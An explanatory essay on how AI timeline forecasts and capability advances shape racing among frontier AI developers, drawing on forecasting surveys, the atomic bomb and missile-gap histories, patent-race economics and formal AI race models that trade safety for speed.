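# How technical advances and expectations of them change competition among AI developers

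## What the question means and how it could be answered

Competition among AI developers is the rivalry between the companies and governments that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known competitors. Their leaders have to decide how many chips to buy, how long to test a model before releasing it and which partners to trust without knowing what AI will be able to do in two years. So they act on forecasts as well as facts. A company that expects a breakthrough next year may cut a safety test short to get there first, or it may ask its rivals to slow down together. Researchers have to study each case to find out which of these happens and whether the forecast influenced it.

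### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time it puts into making models safe and testing them. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

Racing means going faster than one would choose if rivals were not a concern, which is narrower than everyday usage. A company that hurries because customers are waiting is not racing, since it would hurry even without rivals. Talk of a race is also weak evidence of one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects many examples of such talk from company leaders and US officials, but still expresses doubt that a race was under way. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development,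 so that safety work can keep up. Unilateral restraint means slowing down alone, with no assurance that rivals will follow.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes as AI far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.

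Many forecasters now care less about AGI than about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Once this work no longer needs humans, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) track two milestones on this path in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The takeoff period begins when AI automates the programming in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

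A capability advance is any gain in what AI systems can do, and it matters a great deal whether rivals have seen it or only expect it. Rivals can test a newly released model the same day, but they can't test a superhuman AI researcher that nobody has built. Sometimes one developer has made an advance and the others must guess at it. One example comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined from inside the company how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions, so rivals learned that Anthropic had sped up. They learned rather little about how, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

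Expected advances are more useful than actual ones for identifying causes. A released model can affect behaviour by showing what is possible, but also by earning its developer money and moving it ahead. An advance that nobody has made yet can affect behaviour only through what people believe about it.

### Three beliefs that can change behaviour

A developer's choices may depend on how large it thinks the prize is, when it expects the capability to arrive, and how close it thinks its rivals are.

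The prize is what a developer expects to gain by reaching a capability before its rivals, which is less than the total value of the technology. If whoever comes second can copy the result within months and sell it just as well, developers may have little reason to race even if AI is worth a fortune. People who want to go fast therefore tend to describe a prize that only the winner gets. *Against racing to AGI* cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. If that is right, coming second could be a disaster, and great sacrifices to avoid it begin to look acceptable.

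A timeline is a person's or group's belief about when a stated AI capability will arrive. It is best given as probabilities over dates, because a single year leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. Someone whose median is 2050 may still see a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039, and a cautious government might plan for that possibility and ignore the median. A timeline should also specify the event it predicts, because people have different events in mind, and these could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the moment AI takes over AI research, its first impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

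A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, in time or in measured capability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Halstead's forecasting group, cited a gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. How much such a gap matters depends on the timeline. Seven months is negligible to someone who expects AGI in 2050, but it could be most of the time available for safety work to someone who expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027.

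A developer's decisions depend on more than these three beliefs. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecasts and still choose differently, because they have different values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk.

### Where timelines can be read, and how each reading is skewed

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest regular source of forecasts. The research group AI Impacts, which runs a large one, asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but according to Sarma and colleagues, changing how the question is framed can move the predicted date by ten to fifteen years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

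The choice of milestone changes the forecast date much more. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect similar dates, but the medians in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by the need for economic deployment, but the definition asks only whether such machines could exist. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones makes it hard to treat either median as a considered belief.

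Surveyed experts have also underestimated the recent pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, whereas the median forecast for a feat of this kind was about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

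The same expert panel gave its views on AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, said 2047. The experts' overall median is later than 2050, because a 50% overall chance corresponds to the 62.5% mark (0.5/0.8) of the conditional distribution, which falls between 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065.

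Panelists also forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts for experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes.

Forecasting platforms update continuously, which surveys cannot do. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the expected date of a general AI system on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, had fallen from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. By April 2026 the date was August 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part, according to a copy held by the Longterm Wiki. It had barely moved during the years when AI improved fastest. Part of the reason may be that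 the question requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, which a developer that mainly wants to automate its own research can ignore. The forecasters are also self-selected, and they have had almost no chance to learn from mistakes about when general AI will arrive, since no question about its arrival has yet closed.

Executives know more than any survey respondent about unreleased models, but they also have a financial stake in what listeners believe. The AI Now Institute argues that presenting AGI as always on the horizon keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to delay regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise ties shifting timelines to funding cycles and competitive pressure. Some statements are harder to explain this way. The same paper records that in 2011, long before the current boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane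 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

People with a stake in a forecast can still turn out to be right. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. This is one writer's scoring of a short and unusually fast period, so it is weak evidence about promises for the 2030s. Vague predictions are a further problem. Before the METR assessment, an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to work out what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 meant, put its chance at around 6%, and wished the company had stated it more precisely.

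Spending is harder to fake than statements in an interview. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because investors can lose money if they are wrong. Market prices are a related measure of belief. But investment doesn't show exactly what a company believes. A company that builds a data centre may expect superintelligence, may have more demand than its chips can meet, or may doubt AI's prospects but fear being the only large company without a data centre.

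### How the expected date has moved

Each row below uses its own milestone, so the safest comparisons are between rows that share a forecaster and a definition.

| When asked | Who | Milestone | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | Sarma and colleagues |
| 2023 (history) | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
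| 2022 (history) | Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 (history) | Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | AGI, strict definition | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| November 2026 | Lifland and co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (if no deliberate slowdown) | Lifland and colleagues |
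| November 2026 | Lifland and co-authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (if no deliberate slowdown) | Lifland and colleagues |

In the last two rows, the group forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates do not allow for the possibility that developers read the forecasts and slow down.

Members of the AI Futures Project had been moving their forecasts earlier all year. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, the METR assessment then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration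 was due to AI. They translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Patel (2026), a podcaster, also changed his forecast. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030, for reasons he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 possible but less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting to news they could have inferred months earlier.

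Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he objects that they concern only AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and METR did not study the step from AI research to those fields. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. His point about data affects only the forecast for superintelligence, while his point about computing power, if correct, weakens both that forecast and the one for automated research.

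### Why cause is hard to establish

If a developer doubles its spending in the same year that forecasters start to expect AGI a decade sooner, the forecasts may not have caused the spending. A real advance changes expectations, profits and competition together, because better models both persuade people that AGI is near and bring in more revenue. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two had passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario written to show very fast progress, put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. A company with sales like these would be buying chips even if nobody there believed in superintelligence.

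Spending and revenue also influence forecasts. Some forecasting models project AI progress from trends in hardware investment, so higher spending produces earlier dates. The AI Futures Project uses the revenue of the leading AI company as one of its three ways of estimating when coding will be automated, having found that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. A correlation between timelines and revenue would therefore partly reflect how the forecasts were made. Sarma and colleagues add the problem of reflexivity, meaning that forecasts shape what they predict. For example, a company that expects AGI in 2028 and spends accordingly may help bring it about that year.

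Timing can help show whether developers are responding to a new capability or to their beliefs about it. If belief is the cause, behaviour should change after the belief does and before the capability brings in money. November 2026 looks like a promising test case, since the METR assessment changed many forecasts within days and did not itself put a product on sale. But few shifts in belief can be dated this precisely, and large purchases of chips and electricity take so long to arrange that spending in a given month may reflect what executives thought a year or two earlier.

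Stated reasons are stronger evidence when the speaker gains nothing by giving them. An internal memo that gives a rival's expected breakthrough as the reason to shorten testing is strong evidence, much stronger than the same sentence in a pitch to investors.

One can also look for behaviour that current profit does not explain, such as holding back a model that customers would pay for, or funding years of research with no product in view. Many cases are less clear. Anthropic's redactions, for example, are equally consistent with fear of speeding up a dangerous race and with ordinary protection of trade secrets.

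Comparing a developer with another that had similar products and finances but different beliefs would provide persuasive evidence. There is enough disagreement to make this possible. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. But beliefs are not randomly assigned. People who expect AGI soon tend to join, found and fund the companies that pursue it hardest, and those companies also differ from the rest in many other ways. Stronger evidence would come from a single developer whose leaders changed their minds about a rival while little else changed, if researchers could read what those leaders wrote to one another at the time. AI companies keep such records private, but many archives from the weapons programmes of the last century are open.

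## The atomic bomb, the missile gap and patent races, 1939 to 1990

Public records of two American weapons programmes show what officials believed about a rival, when they learned they were wrong, and what they did next. The first programme, the Manhattan Project, built the atomic bomb, and some people now want the United States to repeat it for AI. The second built up intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1957. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the two programmes, calls both mistakes because Germany decided against a bomb project in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. This account is roughly right about Germany but less accurate about the Soviet Union.

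### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was well founded at first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Not much happened until 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943, early enough to affect the war. The American effort then grew quickly. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion.

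The United States spent some of that money only to finish sooner. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped direct the research, advised pursuing five ways of making bomb material simultaneously. Nobody knew which was fastest, and he thought a three-month delay could be fatal if Germany built a bomb first. This was racing in the strict sense, because a country with no rival could have tried the cheapest methods first.

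German officials considered much the same physics but made the opposite decision, largely because they expected a bomb to take longer. In early 1942 the German army judged that fission would not produce a weapon in time to matter in the war, and gave up control of the research. That summer the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and Speer kept the work small. A shorter timeline had helped to launch the rival programme, and neither side knew what the other expected.

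The Allies had little direct evidence of German progress until the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, began work in late 1943. The team followed the armies through Italy, France and Germany. It found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, which showed that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The following April, it dismantled an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. The Allies later held ten German scientists in a bugged house in England, where several of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

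Work on the American bomb did not slow after Strasbourg. The first test took place eight months later, on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Los Alamos weapons laboratory because the German threat had gone. Secrecy partly explains why his colleagues stayed, since few of them would have heard what Alsos had found, but all of them knew about the surrender. By then the project had other purposes. Planners had discussed the Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943, and by 1945 officials hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and strengthen their position against the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, and others because they feared for their careers.

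The belief that Germany might build a bomb first therefore explains why the project began and why it was so hurried, but not why it continued to the end. Accurate news from Germany might have changed the project a great deal in 1942. It was less likely to do so by late 1944, when the main plants were finished or nearly finished and the bomb had another target, Japan.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, traces the number 500 to an earlier scare. Analysts had predicted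 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would need that many to hit its American targets. When the evidence no longer supported that prediction, Air Force intelligence predicted 500 missiles instead.

By early 1960 the agencies expected a somewhat slower build-up, though the Air Force dissented with higher figures for the later years. Bird and Bird's collection lists both projections alongside the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

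| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some analysts saw signs that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than predicted. By August 1959 it had tested 25 ICBMs, where an expert panel had expected 30 to 40. A working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites in 1960 and could confirm only the test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of such a workforce. But spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production, so it was easy to assume that the missiles were hidden. Competition for budgets also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted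 a large missile programme of its own, gave the highest, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

Satellites did the most to settle how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 spy-plane flights. In September 1961 a new national estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), in the State Department's records, lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

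In the new estimate, the agencies attributed the shortfall to a Soviet decision. They concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and continue work on a better one. That is a narrower decision than the one *Are you really in a race?* describes. The agencies still expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Soviet missiles came later and in smaller numbers than Americans had feared.

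By then the American response was well under way. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received their first funding or sped up after the Soviet successes of 1957. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, ordered a faster missile programme within days of becoming president in January 1961. The U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reported that this would bring the submarine-launched Polaris missile forward by nine to ten months. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, investigated the gap and recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that he needed about three weeks to find that it was in America's favour.

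About six weeks later, Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles. His *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961) proposed 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19, and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. He also told Congress that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. McNamara may have remembered the discovery as tidier than it was, since the official estimate in June 1961 was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers.

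The argument for expansion no longer depended on counting Soviet missiles. A Pentagon budget review from early 1961, since published by the State Department, proposed adding about $2 billion to a budget of roughly $42 billion. It noted that American deterrence relied on bombers at about 60 poorly protected bases and recommended buying capacity as insurance against uncertainty, even though it might never be needed.

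The head of Strategic Air Command asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the Air Force chief of staff cut that to 3,000, and McNamara settled on 1,000. He did not know what the Soviet Union intended to build, so as insurance he based the number on what it could build in seven years. The Soviet Union built less than that, and McNamara says in the interview, "We were wrong". He adds that the American surplus eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up. According to his speech "Mutual Deterrence" (1967), the United States by then had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines.

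The missile gap is weaker evidence than the Manhattan Project that false beliefs cause racing. The United States was developing Polaris before Sputnik flew, and its bombers really were vulnerable. The imagined gap probably made the build-up larger and faster, but nobody can say by how much. McNamara's planning method would have produced a surplus even with an accurate count of Soviet missiles, because preparing for the most a rival could do usually leads to building too much.

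### Patent races

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which several firms compete for a patent that goes to the first to make the discovery. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, distinguish early models, in which each firm chooses its investment once, from later ones, in which firms watch each other and respond.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) is one of the early models. Each firm pays a sum x at the start, and this buys it a success rate h, meaning its chance per year of making the discovery. Its rivals have a combined success rate a, the prize is worth V, and the firm discounts future money at a rate r. Its expected profit is

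hV/(a + h + r) − x.

The fraction h/(a + h + r) is the firm's chance of winning, discounted for the wait. When another rival enters, a rises, and someone else is more likely to win first. Each firm therefore spends less, but the firms' combined success rate is higher because there are more of them, so the discovery tends to come sooner.

Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980 and got the opposite result for each firm's spending. In their model a firm pays x every year until somebody wins, so its expected profit is

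(hV − x)/(a + h + r).

W is the value of still being in the race. A firm that makes the discovery today gets V but gives up W, so it gains V − W. A new rival lowers W but not V, which raises the gain from winning now, so each firm spends more. Frontier developers have both kinds of cost, because they commit to data centres years ahead and pay for staff and electricity as they go. The two models therefore don't show whether one more competitor would make the others spend more or less.

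The models also leave out the possibility that firms know who is ahead. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues added this in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), as did Christopher Harris and John Vickers in papers from 1985 and 1987. The main result is that rivals put in the most effort when they are level.

For example, suppose that the first firm to achieve two successes wins a prize of 100. If each firm has one success, the next success decides the race, so both have the full 100 at stake. If each spends 40 on this last round and has an even chance of winning, being tied is worth only 10 (half of 100, minus 40). Now suppose that one firm has a success and the other has none. If the leader succeeds next, it gets 100, and if the laggard does, the leader drops into a tie worth 10, so the leader has 90 at stake. The laggard has only 10 at stake, because a success in the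 next round would only bring it level with the leader.

A firm that falls far behind in a patent race may sensibly give up, after which the leader can relax. In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, which leaves out luck, a firm that is far enough ahead can finish at its own pace because its rival knows that the leader would match any extra effort. Their 1987 model includes luck, which gives the laggard more reason to continue. The leader still works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap between them closes. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a small lead can be decisive if the laggard cannot jump ahead, but is much less so if the laggard can overtake before the leader can react.

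American leaders thought they were behind in 1957 and responded by competing harder. The theory can accommodate this, because a country with fewer missiles still gets most of what it wants if enough of them would survive an attack, whereas the runner-up for a patent gets nothing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also found that players who fell behind in a laboratory game tended to take more unsafe steps. However, this was an exploratory result after the study's planned hypotheses had failed, and the game gave players no option to quit.

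A more basic problem is that the later models assume firms know how much progress their rivals have made. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies didn't know that Germany had already dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb, and they spent as if the race were close.

### What a nearer date changes

Suppose a developer discounts the future at a continuous rate of 10% a year and expects a prize of 100 in 20 years. The prize is worth 100 × e^(−0.1 × 20) today, or 13.5. If the developer comes to expect the prize in 5 years, it is worth 100 × e^(−0.1 × 5), or 60.7. The value of each percentage point of winning chance therefore rises from 0.135 to 0.607, or about 4.5 times as much. A measure that costs 0.4 and adds one point to the chance of winning is worth paying for if the prize is expected in 5 years, but not if it is expected in 20.

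The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, which might suit a patient government better than a company, the same change of date raises the value of a point only 1.6 times. Uncertainty about the date also reduces the effect. If the prize has a constant chance of arriving each year, as in Loury's model, average waits of 20 and 5 years give present values of 33 and 67, so the value only doubles, because a developer with an average wait of 20 years still has some chance of the prize coming soon.

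A nearer date also gives competitors a reason to spend less, because extra spending has less time to change who wins. Consider a data centre that takes three years to build and then makes its owner 5% faster. If the race ends in 20 years, the data centre runs for 17 of them and gains its owner about ten months. If the race ends in 5 years, it runs for only two and gains little more than one month. If every month gained adds equally to the chance of winning, the data centre adds 8.5 times fewer percentage points in the shorter race. Each point is worth 4.5 times as much, so the data centre's value as a way of winning falls by almost half.

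Dropping a month of safety testing, by contrast, gains a month whether the race ends in 5 years or in 20, so the value of this shortcut rises by the full factor of 4.5. On these assumptions, a shorter timeline would make developers more inclined to cut tests and less inclined to start slow construction projects. The assumption that a month always counts the same is questionable, though, because a short race leaves less time for bad luck to wipe out a lead. That makes every month gained more valuable, including those gained from the data centre.

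### Where AI differs from a patent race

A patent lets one firm exclude all the others, and no AI developer has that power. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, and both have very large revenues. A laggard that can still earn that much has much less reason to give up than the laggard in Harris and Vickers's models. The assumption of a single winner would fit AI better if automated AI research let the first developer to achieve it steadily widen its lead, and some developers may already be acting on that expectation.

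It is also unclear where an AI race would end. A patent race ends once someone makes the discovery, but AI developers release one model after another, and a company that is behind one year can lead the next. Developers may also have different goals. One may care most about automating research, while another wants to build robots or a profitable assistant. A forecast that one of these milestones will arrive sooner could change one developer's behaviour and hardly affect its rival's.

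At worst, a firm in a patent race spends its money and comes second. An AI developer could come first and still lose everything in a disaster that its own haste helped cause, and so could the developer it beat. Fudenberg and Koh add this shared danger to the older theory of patent races. The danger gives even a selfish firm a reason to want the leader to slow down, including when that firm is the leader.

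## The first formal models of an AI race, 2013 to 2023

In 2013, long before Fudenberg and Koh's work, formal models began to include the possibility that haste could ruin the winner along with everyone else. In the models of the next ten years, a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, which raises both its chance of winning and the chance that its victory ends in disaster. The models differ in how near the goal is, how much luck matters and what rivals know about one another. They also reach different conclusions about whether the leader or the laggard poses the greater risk.

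### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

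A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that expects the winner to take the whole market has high enmity towards even a friendly rival, so e also measures how much better it is for a team to win than to lose to a rival.

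The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with shortcuts. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so shortcuts rarely change who wins. If µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any completely careful one.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

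If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The paper argues that this case should be taken seriously because AI researchers know their budget and staff but not how hard AI is to build. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth es more to it than a rival's win, because s − (1 − e)s = es, so its expected payoff rises by esε/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals this loss when s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or 1 if 1 is smaller.

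If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones.

If every team has full information, only the best team's lead over the second-best, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

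### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Take two companies with e = 1 and µ = 2, where company A has a capability of 1.5 and company B has 1.2. If they know nothing, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, A leads by only 0.3 and must cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

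Knowledge has the opposite effect when the companies are far apart. If B's capability were 0.3, A would have a lead of 1.2 and could be completely safe, as long as it knew this. Without that knowledge it would still choose 0.75. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
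|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities never lowers the risk. Whether the risk is higher when teams know both capabilities (public knowledge) or only their own (private knowledge) depends on µ and e. Private knowledge leads to high risk only when the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak, while under public knowledge it is enough that the teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

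More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With e = 1, µ = 2 and public knowledge, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%. The exception is when knowledge is private and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

The model has no dates, so a breakthrough expected next year has the same effect as one expected in 2060. An expected advance can enter the model only through e, if teams come to believe the first powerful AI will give its owner more, or through µ, if they come to believe shortcuts will decide the race. News about a rival also matters. For example, METR's report on Anthropic moved other developers slightly from private towards public knowledge.

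Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and no uncertainty about how safe a project is. The second may be more serious, because real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and the one that underestimates the danger most will tend to take the fewest precautions. Teams in the model also can't drop out or make agreements.

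Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added an agreement in which every company promises to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. This makes losing less painful and so lowers enmity. In the case with e = 1, µ = 2 and public knowledge, if both companies pledge half the prize and each considers the donation 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 25%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, even though it must give away half the prize if it wins. Bova and colleagues recognise that enforcement is the weak point, because the winner may be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

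### What changes when the goal is near

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which the distance to the goal is a variable, so it directly shows how short timelines affect the race. The letters s and c change meaning here, with s now standing for speed and c for the cost of safety.

Two developers each need W rounds of work to reach a prize B, and in each round they share a market worth b. A safe developer pays c per round for safety, while a careless one pays nothing and works s times as fast, finishing in W/s rounds. The careless developer loses everything in a disaster with probability p_r. In each round, customers also discover its carelessness with probability p_fo, and it then earns nothing from the market that round. Two developers of the same type finish together and split the prize, but a careless developer beats a safe one and takes all of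 it.

The table gives the average payoff per round, first with 100 rounds to go and then with 10,000. Both cases use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.5.

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | W = 100 | W = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Careless | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Careless | Safe | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1)] | 60.5 | 1.1 |
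| Careless | Careless | (1 − p_r)[sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²)b/2] | 30.6 | 0.9 |

A developer's best choice depends on how many rounds are left, even when the danger, the prize and the market stay the same. With 100 rounds to go, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, even though carelessness brings a 60% chance of losing everything and both would be better off if both were safe. With 10,000 rounds to go, a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does.

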